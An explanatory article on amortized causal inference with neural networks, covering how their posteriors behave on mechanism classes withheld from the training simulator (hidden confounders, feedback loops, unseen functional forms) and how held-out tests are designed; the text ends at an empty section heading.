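# Testing amortized causal inference on withheld mechanism classes: hidden confounders, feedback loops and unseen functional forms

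## What are amortized causal inference and held-out mechanism classes?

Causal inference means estimating what an intervention would do, such as whether a drug lowers the risk of a disease or how a rise in interest rates changes spending. Often the only available data are records of what happened without an intervention. Traditionally, an analyst proposes a causal model for each new dataset, then chooses, tunes and runs an estimator that fits the model. Amortized causal inference moves nearly all of this work into training one neural network. Researchers train the network on a very large number of simulated datasets, whose causes and effects they know because they wrote the simulator, then apply it unchanged to new data. In a single pass, the network returns a probability distribution over causal graphs or effects.

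Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, timed three such networks on a benchmark derived from a job-training study. All three ran one to two orders of magnitude faster than conventional estimators, counting the time those estimators need for training and tuning. But the networks depend on the simulator. If it leaves out a class of causal mechanism, the network has had no training on that class. A held-out mechanism-class test measures this dependence by removing a class from the simulator and then testing the network on it.

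### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that generates each variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. A small example has two variables:

X = N₁

Y = 0.8X + N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are independent Gaussian noises with mean 0 and variances 1 and 0.36, so X and Y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The equals sign means assignment, as in a computer program, so X is set first and Y is computed from it. An equation together with its noise is called a mechanism. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which here gives X → Y. A graph is acyclic if no chain of arrows returns to its starting point.

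Observing X = 2 means selecting the cases in which X equals 2. Intervening, written do(X = 2), means replacing the equation for X with X = 2 and leaving the other equation unchanged. In this example, Y averages 1.6 either way. Observing Y and intervening on it give different results, however. Among cases where Y equals 2, X averages 1.6, but under do(Y = 2), X still averages 0 because Y does not appear in the equation for X. Stith and colleagues illustrate the difference with storks. European regions with more storks also have more births, so a model can predict births from storks quite well, but that does not mean importing storks would raise the number of births.

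Four differences between causal worlds matter for the tests to come. The functional form is the shape of the equations, such as linear or curved. The noise distribution may be Gaussian, skewed, or heavy-tailed (prone to extreme values). A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that influences two or more of the recorded variables. A feedback loop exists where X influences Y and Y influences X, directly or through other variables. A mechanism class is a family of worlds that share one such feature.

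These differences can be invisible in the data. With suitable noise variances, each of the four worlds below produces the same Gaussian cloud of points as the example above, with correlation 0.8 and an average Y of 1.6 among cases where X happens to be 2. However, the effect of the intervention differs among these worlds.

| World | Equations | Average of Y under do(X = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = N₁; Y = 0.8X + N₂ | 1.6 |
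| Y causes X | Y = N₁; X = 0.8Y + N₂ | 0 |
| A hidden H causes both | X = 0.894H + N₁; Y = 0.894H + N₂ | 0 |
| X and Y cause each other | X = 0.5Y + N₁; Y = 0.5X + N₂ | 1.0 |

### Identifiability, priors and posteriors

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, given the assumed mechanism classes. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) apply this to graphs in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, where a causal model is identifiable if no SCM with a different graph can produce the same distribution. Stith and colleagues apply it to effects, which are identifiable within a set of worlds if any two worlds in the set that produce the same observational data also agree on the effect. An effect can be identifiable even when the graph is not. For example, if the only possibilities left in the table are "Y causes X"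 and "a hidden H causes both", we cannot find the graph, but we know that setting X does nothing to Y.

Collecting more data does not help with any of this, since the four clouds agree exactly. For acyclic graphs without hidden confounders, data alone generally narrow the graph down only to a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences among the variables. To go further one has to restrict the mechanisms. The best-known restrictions that make the whole graph identifiable are these:

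- Linear non-Gaussian: each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that is not Gaussian.
- Nonlinear additive noise: each effect is a nonlinear function of its causes, plus noise.
- Post-nonlinear: each effect is an invertible nonlinear distortion of such a sum, g(f(causes) + noise).

*DAG-FM* (2026) presents the post-nonlinear result as a generalization of the additive-noise one. All of these results rely on an asymmetry between cause and effect. If the noises in the first example were uniform instead of Gaussian, regressing Y on X, the true direction, would leave a residual independent of X. Regressing X on Y would leave a residual that is uncorrelated with Y but whose spread still varies with Y, which shows that this direction is wrong. The asymmetry disappears when the relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note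 in *FoundCause* that the guarantees assume unlimited data, rest on other assumptions that are hard to verify, and weaken to equivalence classes of graphs when there are hidden confounders.

Bayesian inference uses probabilities to represent what remains undetermined. A prior assigns a probability to each candidate causal model before the data arrive, and the posterior is the revised distribution afterwards. For a graph G and a dataset D, the posterior is proportional to P(D | G) × P(G), which is how well the graph accounts for the data times how probable it was beforehand. If the prior splits evenly between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", with the equations in the table, the posterior should stay at fifty-fifty however many observations arrive. In an identifiable class, the posterior concentrates on the true graph as data accumulate, provided that the prior gave the true process some weight.

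Computing the posterior exactly is rarely possible. The number of acyclic graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables (ten allow more than 10¹⁸), and computing P(D | G) requires averaging over every set of equations consistent with the graph.

### How amortization works

Amortized inference avoids that computation by training a network to produce its result. The distribution over simulated worlds is the training prior, and the procedure, which Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, set out for interventions, runs in outline as follows:

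1. Draw a world from the training prior: first a graph, then an equation and a noise distribution for each variable.
2. Simulate a dataset of passive observations from that world.
3. Record the right answer. For a graph network this is the graph; for an effect network it comes from carrying out an intervention in the same simulated world.
4. Feed the observations to the network, compute the log-probability that its output assigns to the right answer, and adjust the weights to raise it.
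5. Repeat with fresh worlds, then freeze the weights and apply the network to new datasets.

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, trained in this way to output Bayesian predictions. It takes a whole dataset as input, much as a language model takes a prompt. Training can take little compute. The effect network Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters and trained on millions of simulated worlds in 48 hours on one graphics card. Real datasets could hardly replace the simulated ones, because they don't come with the right answer for step 3.

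This produces a posterior even though nobody ever computes one. Suppose one dataset turns up 1,000 times in training, 700 times from a world where X causes Y and 300 times from a world where Y causes X. (Exact repeats never happen with continuous data, but the same reasoning applies to near-repeats.) The network gives the same output each time, a probability q that X causes Y. Its total score is 700 log q + 300 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. The posterior probability is defined as the share of worlds where X causes Y among all worlds in the training prior that produce this dataset, weighted by how often they produce it, so it is also 0.7.

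The general version, which Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning*, derive, splits the average loss into two parts:

−E[log q(G | D)] = E[H(p(G | D))] + E[KL(p(G | D) ‖ q(G | D))]

In this equation, q is the network's output, p is the exact posterior under the training prior, and H is the entropy of that posterior, which does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss is lowest exactly when q equals p. A real network, with finite size and training, stops somewhat short of this minimum, and the remaining gap is the amortization error.

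The averages in that equation run only over datasets from the training prior. A dataset that no world in the prior could plausibly have produced carries almost no weight in the loss, so the loss barely constrains the network's output for it. Montagna and colleagues conclude that an analyst using an amortized method makes assumptions through the choice of training data, just as one using a classical method makes them through the choice of algorithm.

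### Networks that output graphs

Three designs recur in the literature: CSIvA, introduced in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues); AVICI (Lorch and colleagues); and the Bayesian Causal Neural Process (BCNP), from *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Dhir, Ashman and colleagues, 2024). All three process the data in much the same way. A transformer alternates between comparing the variables within each sample and comparing the samples of each variable, then condenses each variable into a summary vector. The designs differ in how they turn these summaries into a graph, which determines what kinds of uncertainty they can express.

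CSIvA predicts the table of possible arrows one entry at a time, and each entry depends on the ones before it. It can therefore represent "either this arrow or that one, but not both". It does not rule out cycles, and its probabilities can depend on the order of the dataset's columns. Ke and colleagues normally feed the model's most likely answer at each step back into it, which yields a single graph, but one can also draw samples.

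AVICI outputs a separate probability for every possible arrow and treats the arrows as independent. An optional penalty during training pushes the probabilities towards acyclic graphs, but only on average. Without the penalty, AVICI can represent feedback loops. Lorch and colleagues chose a definition of causal structure that allows such loops, but they assume that no common cause is missing from the data.

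BCNP generates whole acyclic graphs. It samples an ordering of the variables, then samples whether the earlier variable in each pair points to the later one. Every arrow runs forward in the ordering, so no loop can form. Sampling many graphs shows the spread of the posterior, including which arrows tend to occur together.

Dhir and colleagues showed the difference with a version of the two-variable problem above. They generated linear Gaussian data, half from X → Y and half from Y → X, and standardized both variables so the data could not reveal the direction. They trained all three networks on such data and drew 500 graphs from each for 100 test datasets. A correct network would give each direction half the time. BCNP gave X → Y in 50% of samples and Y → X in 49%, with no edge in the remaining 1%. CSIvA gave 49% and 51%. AVICI gave X → Y in 26% and Y → X in 23%. Another 32% of its samples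 had no edge, although the variables were plainly correlated, and 19% had arrows both ways.

AVICI's figures follow from treating the two arrows as independent. They correspond to probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.42 for the two arrows, which multiply to give the 19%. Each probability is fairly sensible for its own arrow, but the format cannot represent the fact that exactly one of the two exists. A low or middling edge probability from AVICI is therefore hard to interpret, because it can reflect doubt about the direction of the link, doubt about whether there is any link, or both.

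None of the three has an output for a hidden confounder, but FoundCause returns a second table with the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden common cause. Blöbaum and colleagues compared twelve amortized methods for finding graphs and credit only two, their own and a network named CDFM, with any such output. Without one, BCNP cannot give the right answer on a test dataset with a hidden confounder. At best, its samples would spread over many wrong graphs.

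### Networks that output effects

Other networks predict the effects of treatments without outputting a causal graph. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter et al., 2025) outputs the distribution of an individual's outcome under a treatment. Its training prior includes hidden confounders and effects that no amount of observational data can identify. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari et al., 2025) outputs a distribution over the average outcome under each treatment, which gives an interval for the treatment effect. Its training prior includes only data-generating processes without hidden confounding between treatment and outcome.

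An outcome and its average are different targets, as the two-variable example shows. If the prior is split evenly between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", then under do(X = 2) the distribution of the average of Y has two spikes, at 1.6 and 0, one for each explanation. The distribution of Y itself is a broad hump centred on 0.8, which mixes uncertainty about the causal direction with the ordinary noise in Y. A known causal direction with a lot of noise could give a hump nearly as broad. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) makes the related point that getting from uncertainty about outcomes to uncertainty about a derived quantity, such as an average, takes a further layer of inference.

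The same work leaves Do-PFN out of its analysis because a prior with non-identifiable effects makes it overestimate uncertainty. That criticism seems right if hidden confounding is known to be absent, and Robertson and colleagues did find Do-PFN slightly underconfident on identifiable problems. If hidden confounding is possible, however, the wider uncertainty is appropriate. Balazadeh and colleagues argue instead for a prior that contains only identifiable worlds. They prove that estimates from the exact posterior converge on the true average outcomes as data accumulate if and only if the prior is restricted in this way. The theorem covers only true worlds inside the prior, so it gives no guarantee for the worlds excluded to make the prior identifiable. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) observes that causal PFNs differ mainly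 in which causal structures their priors commit to. Each therefore already has a withheld class, whether or not anyone has tested the network on it.

### The held-out class test

Researchers deliberately remove every world of one mechanism class from the training prior, train the network on what is left, and then test it on datasets from the removed class. They know the correct answer for each dataset because they simulated it.

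Tests should score a network's uncertainty as well as its accuracy, which is often poor when the equations are of an unseen kind, as Montagna and colleagues found for CSIvA. For example, an effect network might have a training prior that contains only worlds where X causes Y, and then receive data from the world where a hidden H causes both. The exact posterior under that prior puts the average of Y under do(X = 2) at 1.6, with an interval that shrinks as the dataset grows, but the true value is 0. A second network might have the same error in its best guess but return an interval from −1 to 3. Only the second network gives its user a reason for caution, which would matter most to someone estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

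Coverage, the share of test cases in which the interval contains the true value, shows whether a model's uncertainty widens or collapses on a held-out class. The uncertainty widens if the intervals grow enough to keep coverage at its stated level, and it collapses if they stay narrow and miss the true value.

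## What should a posterior do when the true mechanism was never in its prior?

Training pushes a network towards the exact posterior under its training prior, so knowing what that posterior would do on a held-out class helps us judge what a real network does there. In most cases, the exact posterior collapses as data accumulate, putting more and more probability on some world that the prior does contain. This is consistent with Bayes' rule.

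### Zero prior, zero posterior

Bayes' rule has a convenient form for comparing two mechanism classes, A and B:

P(B | D) / P(A | D) = [P(D | B) / P(D | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

The data D can only multiply the odds that the analyst started with. Suppose B is true, the analyst gave it a probability of one in a million, and each observation favours B over A by an average factor of 1.01. These factors compound, so about 1,400 observations bring the two classes level, and after 2,800, B leads by a million to one. But if the analyst gave B a probability of exactly zero, it stays at zero however many observations there are. The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name Cromwell's rule for the resulting advice, which is to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles.

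Withholding a mechanism class from training gives it a prior probability of zero. No training dataset comes from that class, so the loss penalizes any probability the model assigns to it.

### Where the probability goes instead

The posterior probabilities must still add up to one, so they are divided among the mechanisms in the prior even though none of them is the true one. For example, a prior for a fair coin might contain only two equally probable coins, one with a 60% chance of heads and one with a 30% chance. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the data are about 800 times more likely under the 60% coin than under the 30% coin, so the 60% coin has a posterior probability of more than 99.8%. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the factor is about 10²⁹, and almost all the posterior probability is on the 60% coin, although the real coin is fair.

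The general rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. If P₀ is the true distribution of the data, and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions that two worlds in the prior imply, then as the number of observations n grows,

(1/n) log [P₁(D) / P₂(D)] → KL(P₀ ‖ P₂) − KL(P₀ ‖ P₁)

The divergence from the truth is 0.020 for the 60% coin and 0.087 for the 30% coin. The difference of 0.067 per toss adds up to 6.7 over 100 tosses, and e^6.7 is about 800. The posterior concentrates exponentially fast on the world with the smallest divergence, however poorly that world fits in absolute terms, because Bayes' rule only compares the worlds in the prior with one another.

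*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions all the posterior probability ends up on a limiting set of parameter values, which depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, such as models of an unknown curve. It proved that the posterior settles near the distribution with the smallest divergence from the truth if the prior puts enough probability close to that distribution and the model is not too complex. For smooth models with finitely many parameters, *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) showed that the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n,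 as it would if the model were right. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) dropped the technical smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameter, given a log-concave prior.

So correct Bayesian updating from a wrong prior can produce collapse. The interval narrows at the usual rate around a point that may be far from the truth, and if it is, coverage falls towards zero as the dataset grows.

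The conditions on these theorems matter for causal priors, though. One problem is ties, where two wrong models are equally close to the truth. This happens if the two coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time and the true coin is fair. The posterior odds for the 60% coin then depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, and each extra head multiplies them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, a surplus of 100 in either direction is ordinary, and it gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one for one coin or the other. Further tosses can reverse which coin the odds favor. Berk likewise gives an example in which the posterior never converges over the limiting set.

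A graph posterior could behave like this if X → Y and Y → X, each with its best available equations, fit data from an unseen mechanism class equally badly but in different ways. The posterior would then be almost certain of one direction, and which one would depend on sampling noise.

By default, we should expect the posterior to collapse onto the closest single distribution, but this can fail when the set of distributions in the model is not convex. A set of distributions is convex if every average of its members also belongs to it. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews simulations with a non-convex model in which the posterior settled on the best-fitting average of several distributions instead of the closest single one. A prior that joins several causal classes will rarely be convex, because averaging a world where X causes Y with one where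 Y causes X generally gives a distribution that belongs to neither class. The exact posterior may therefore stay spread over several wrong worlds. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with examples that concentration needs more than the usual requirement of some prior probability near the closest distribution.

Misspecification can also give an interval the wrong width even when its centre is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a model that assumes normal data with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. The posterior centres on the true mean even if the variance is wrong, but the 95% interval always extends 1.96/√n to each side, whatever the real spread of the data. If the true standard deviation is 3, the interval contains the mean only 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be and almost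 always contains the mean.

A wrong prior sometimes does little harm to the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian regression that assumes normal errors can still recover the true regression function when the errors are not normal, because the distribution in the model closest to the true one has the right regression function. A held-out class of noise might therefore leave an effect estimate almost unchanged, but a hidden confounder can bias it.

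### A hidden confounder, worked through

Let U, N₁ and N₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = U + N₁

Y = bX + U + N₂

The true value of b is 0, so X has no effect on Y. For example, X could be the dose of a drug, Y a symptom score and U the unrecorded severity of the illness. Sicker patients take larger doses and have worse symptoms.

An analyst whose prior excludes hidden confounders will estimate b by regressing Y on X. The variance of X is 2 and its covariance with Y is 1, so the slope is about 1/2. The residual variance of Y is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. With n = 1,000 observations, the standard error is √(1.5 / (1,000 × 2)), or 0.027. The 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55, but the true b is 18 standard errors from the estimate.

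A world without confounding, in which X has variance 2 and Y equals 0.5X plus independent normal noise of variance 1.5, produces exactly the same joint distribution, so the divergence between the truth and the closest world in the prior is zero. Statisticians commonly call a model well specified if some value of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition before proposing a modified one. By the common definition, the model without confounding is well specified here. It is wrong only about what would happen under an intervention, so no detection method that looks only at the distribution of X and Y could find the error.

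Now let the prior admit confounding. Write the regression slope as b + c, where c is the bias from the hidden variable (its true value here is 0.5). The data pin down the sum and are silent about how it divides. Give b a flat prior, and give c a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Since the data reveal nothing about c, its posterior is the same as its prior, and the uncertainty about b is the uncertainty about the slope plus the uncertainty about the bias:

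Var(b | D) = 1.5 / (2n) + 0.5²

At n = 1,000 this variance is 0.00075 + 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 1.48, which includes the true value. More data shrink only the first term, which is already negligible. The table adds two more priors.

| Prior on the confounding bias c | 95% interval for b, n = 1,000 | 95% interval for b, n = 100,000 | Contains the true value 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
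| None: c is exactly 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.495 to 0.505 | No |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | −0.48 to 1.48 | −0.48 to 1.48 | Yes |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | No |
| 90% chance that c is 0, 10% chance of the normal with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.16 to 0.84 | No |

The last two rows show that giving the class some prior probability isn't enough in this case. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the analyst allows for confounding but expects it to be weak, and the interval misses the true effect. The last row looks like an application of Cromwell's rule, but it fails because worlds with and without confounding fit the data equally well. The 10% therefore stays at 10% however much data the analyst collects, and it would have to be about 16% for the 95% interval to reach zero. The class in the earlier example overcame million-to-one prior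 odds because the classes there fit the data differently.

All four intervals are also centred on 0.5. Including the class in the prior widens the posterior but doesn't move its best guess, because under a prior centred on zero the bias is as likely to be positive as negative.

### Two classes with one distribution

Classes of equations can overlap in the same way. Montagna and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work by Hoyer and colleagues, in which a linear model in one direction and a nonlinear model in the other imply the same distribution. The linear model is

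Y = −X + N

where X and N are independent and both have the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution with density exp(−x − e^(−x)). The nonlinear model runs the other way:

X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M

Here Y has a logistic distribution, with density e^(−y) / (1 + e^(−y))², and M is independent noise with density exp(−2m − e^(−m)).

To check that the two agree, write out the joint density of X and Y under each. The linear model gives the density of X at x times the density of N at y + x. The nonlinear model gives the density of Y at y times the density of M at x − log(1 + e^(−y)). In the nonlinear case the factors of (1 + e^(−y))² cancel, and both products come to

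p(x, y) = exp(−2x − y − e^(−x)(1 + e^(−y)))

No amount of data could distinguish the two models, but they predict different results under intervention. Under do(X = 2), Y averages −2 + 0.58 = −1.42 in the linear model, where 0.58 is the mean of the Gumbel noise. In the nonlinear model, Y stays at its usual average of 0.

Each model belongs to a class that is normally identifiable by itself. From the same data, an analyst who assumes a linear equation with non-Gaussian noise can conclude that X causes Y, while one who assumes a nonlinear equation with additive noise can conclude that Y causes X. An analyst who allows for both classes cannot determine the direction from the data.

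Montagna and colleagues tested whether the graph network CSIvA follows this logic. They trained it on data from the linear model alone, from the nonlinear model alone, and from a 50:50 mixture, repeating each training three times. They then counted errors on 1,500 test datasets of 1,500 observations each. The networks trained on a single model got the direction right on new data from that model. The networks trained on the mixture were wrong about half the time, no better than chance. In a companion experiment, they trained CSIvA on various mixtures of linear and nonlinear models with Gaussian noise. None of these networks beat chance on linear Gaussian data, where the direction is not identifiable.

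An error rate of one half is the best that any method could achieve on the mixture. It does not show what probabilities the network assigned, since a network that always assigned 50% to each direction would have the same error rate as one that assigned 99% to a random direction. Linear Gaussian data provide better evidence, because when Dhir and colleagues trained CSIvA on that problem, its sampled graphs split almost evenly between the two directions.

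From the same example, we can predict without an experiment what will happen with held-out classes. If a network trained only on the linear model receives data from the nonlinear one, the datasets will look exactly like its training data. It must therefore answer "X causes Y" as confidently as it did in training, and it will be wrong. A larger network or longer training would not help.

Exact coincidences of this kind are rare. Montagna and colleagues call the example rather artificial, and argue that among post-nonlinear models, which include both classes here, the non-identifiable cases make up a negligible part of the space of distributions. With finite data, near-coincidences also matter, and they are more common. Still, for most pairs of equation classes, adding the missing class to the prior should make it possible to determine the causal direction from the data.

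### When the network does not return the posterior

Everything so far concerns the exact posterior, but a network may return something else on unfamiliar data. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for amortized inference, compares amortized networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that samples from the posterior for one dataset at a time. If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. An amortized network can deviate from that posterior when real data differ from the simulations it was trained on. Its output then reflects the training distribution and the quirks of the architecture, and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

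Error on a held-out class thus has two sources. The first is misspecification, which separates the exact posterior under the training prior from the posterior under a prior that includes the true class. Amortization error adds to this. The confounding example has little amortization error because its data look like ordinary training data, so a well-trained network should return roughly 0.45 to 0.55, as Bayes' rule requires under the training prior. Amortization error becomes a concern when the held-out class produces datasets unlike those seen in training.

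Schmitt and colleagues measured that error directly in a psychological model of quick two-way decisions. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision. They trained a network on simulations to infer the model's five parameters from reaction times, then replaced 10% of the reaction times in the test data with contaminants that the simulator could not produce. For 100 datasets in each condition, they compared the network's posterior with an MCMC posterior for the same uncontaminated model, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

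| Test data | Median distance between network and MCMC posteriors |
|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 |
| 10% very slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10% fast guesses and slow responses | 1.90 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |

Both methods applied the same wrong model to the same data, so the added distance is amortization error. It varied greatly with the kind of contamination. For slow responses, the range of results overlapped the range for clean data. The distance does not show whether the network's posterior was too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place.

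In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues found that a network's errors depended on how many numbers it used to summarize each dataset. The network had to estimate the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 observations, a problem whose exact posterior has a simple formula. Two summary numbers are enough for this problem, and with two the network stayed fairly close to the exact posterior mean when the researchers changed the variance of the data or mixed in another kind of noise. With four, its errors under the same changes were larger. Presumably the extra numbers picked up features of the data that had never mattered in training, and the rest of the network had not learned to ignore them. The exact posterior is the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the network.

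This makes it hard to interpret a network whose posterior widens on a held-out class. The posterior may have widened appropriately because the data differ from the training data, or the output may just happen to be diffuse there, in which case a network with another architecture or random seed might have narrowed. The error from the wrong prior and the error from poor training can also offset each other. If the exact posterior under the wrong prior spans 0.45 to 0.55 and a poorly trained network returns −0.5 to 1.5, only the network's interval contains the true value.

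Dhir and colleagues separate the same two gaps when they discuss data from outside the training distribution. They note that if the network reproduces its training posterior perfectly, its performance depends on how well that posterior matches the one appropriate to the new data. They expect a network that reproduces it imperfectly to do worse still, which is reasonable but not guaranteed, as the offsetting errors above show. More training data and a larger network can reduce amortization error, but only a change to the training prior can close the gap between the two posteriors.

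Amortization also weakens the protection that a small prior probability gives, because a network needs to see a class regularly in training. By Bayes' rule, a class with a prior of one in a million can still become the most probable after enough observations. But it would most likely never appear in a training run of 15,000 datasets, the number that Montagna and colleagues normally used, so the network could not learn to recognize it. Schmitt and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which the real data lie within the simulator's range but in a region it rarely samples. They warn that with few simulations, the network's posterior may be poor there even though the model is correct.

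### When the right answer is narrow

It is tempting to conclude that a good network should always widen on a class it has never seen. Whether it should depends on what the data could have shown. Suppose X is standard normal, X is known to cause Y without any confounding, and

Y = X² + N

where N is standard normal noise. The question is the average of Y under do(X = 2), and the true answer is 4. If the prior contains only straight lines with normal noise, the closest line is flat at a height of 1, because the curve rises equally on both sides of zero. With 1,000 observations and flat priors on the coefficients, the exact posterior gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 1.24. It has collapsed onto the wrong answer. If the prior also admits quadratic curves, the interval is about 3.81 to 4.19, which is correct and slightly narrower than the wrong one.

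The prior weight on curves hardly matters here. Each observation multiplies the odds of the true curve over the best line by about 1.7 on average, so roughly 25 observations would overcome prior odds of a million to one against the curve, plus a few more to estimate the coefficients. In the confounding example, no number of observations could change the weight on the missing class.

The ideal posterior on a held-out class therefore depends on whether the quantity being estimated is identifiable once the prior includes that class. The curve is identifiable, so its ideal posterior is narrow and correct, but the effect of X under linear Gaussian confounding is not, so its ideal posterior stays wide however much data arrive. An interval from −2 to 10 for the curve would contain the truth but discard nearly all the information in the data. For a user who cannot enlarge the prior, it would still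 be safer than the confident interval around 1.

Adding a mechanism class to the prior can also make the posterior less informative when the original prior was right. In the Gumbel example, a network trained only on the linear model is correct about linear data. Adding the nonlinear model to its training prior turns that correct answer into a 50:50 split, since the same data could have come from either model. Allowing for linear Gaussian confounding makes the posterior less informative on every dataset. If there was no confounding and the true slope is 0.5, the interval of −0.48 to 1.48 is far wider than someone who knew there was no confounding would need. Held-out tests need a comparison model with the missing class in its prior, because it is hard to judge the width of an interval without knowing what interval such a model would have produced.

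## How is a held-out mechanism-class test built and scored?

A held-out test needs two networks. One trains without the mechanism class in question, and the comparison model trains with it, so a difference between them on that class points to the gap in the training prior. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Define the classes by a structural feature, so that every simulated world clearly belongs to one class or another. Montagna and colleagues define theirs by the type of equation and the type of noise. "Nonlinear-gaussian" is one class, for example, and "linear-uniform" is another.
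2. Remove one class from the training prior and train a network on the rest.
3. Train the comparison model with the same architecture and the same number of datasets, but with the class put back. Train several copies of each network from different random starting points, since a single pair might differ by luck.
4. Keep the number of variables and the number of observations the same in training and testing. Montagna and colleagues use two variables and 1,500 observations throughout. If the test datasets were also larger than the training datasets, an error could come from either change.
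5. Test both networks on fresh datasets from the classes that both have seen. Montagna and colleagues compared CSIvA at this stage with two conventional algorithms, each designed for one class, and most of its trained versions made almost no errors.
6. Test both networks on datasets from the withheld class, and score their uncertainty as well as their accuracy.

This gives four sets of results, each with its own use.

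| | Datasets from seen classes | Datasets from the withheld class |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained without the class | Whether training worked at all | Whether uncertainty widens or collapses |
| Comparison model | What the broader prior costs when the extra class is absent | How much certainty the data could support |

On small problems, running MCMC under both priors is also worthwhile because it provides a reference for measuring amortization error, as Schmitt and colleagues did. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that MCMC can provide this reference for any dataset, including one that the training simulator would never produce.

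### Classes, parameter ranges and combinations

Many tests called "out-of-distribution" change something milder than the mechanism class. Lorch and colleagues trained one version of AVICI on linear equations and tested it on linear equations with coefficients from unseen ranges. A network trained on linear equations with slopes up to 2 may well cope with a slope of 4, because the equation is still a weighted sum. They report the harder test in an appendix, where they tested the network trained on linear equations on nonlinear ones, and vice versa. Their main tests did change the class of noise, from Gaussian noise with a constant spread to Cauchy and Laplace noise whose spread depends on other variables.

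A test can also withhold only a combination of familiar components, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did with equations, graphs and noise in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*. Such a combination has zero prior probability, as a withheld class does. But the network was trained on every component, so the test mostly measures whether it learned the components separately.

Changing one component at a time makes errors easier to trace. Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arrow*, a paper that introduces a graph network of that name, replaced the familiar graphs with "small-world" graphs, then the familiar equations with splines (curves joined from polynomial pieces), then the familiar noise with gamma noise, and finally all three at once. *DAG-FM* has a similar set of tests, plus one in which familiar and unfamiliar equations occur together. Its unseen equations have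 the form

Y = h(f(X) + g(X)U)

where U is noise and h is an invertible nonlinear function. Nobody has settled in theory whether this form makes the graph identifiable, although networks do recover many of the graphs in practice. So we don't know from theory how confident a perfect network should be on these datasets, and only a comparison model could give an estimate.

### What existing models have already left out

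Published graph networks, like the causal PFNs of the first section, already have withheld classes. Thompson and colleagues compared the training data of seven such networks on four axes. They counted dataset shape as varied only if both the number of variables and the number of observations changed during training.

| Network | Graph family | Functional form | Noise | Dataset shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
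| AVICI | Varied | Varied | Varied | Fixed |
| CSIvA | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| BCNP | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| SEA | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Varied |
| ADAG | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Varied |
| CauScale | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| Arrow | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied |

Five of the seven trained only on Gaussian noise in their main versions, so any other noise is a withheld class for them. The axes don't include hidden confounders or feedback loops.

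The table shows whether an axis varies, but gives little indication of how much. Thompson and colleagues rate Arrow's training diversity "very high" because all four axes vary, but its equations are only linear functions or small neural networks. In the causal discovery benchmark *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted equations into 16 families and found that Arrow's documented training data covered two of them. By the same count, AVICI also covered two and FoundCause covered 13.

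### How a withheld class leaks back in

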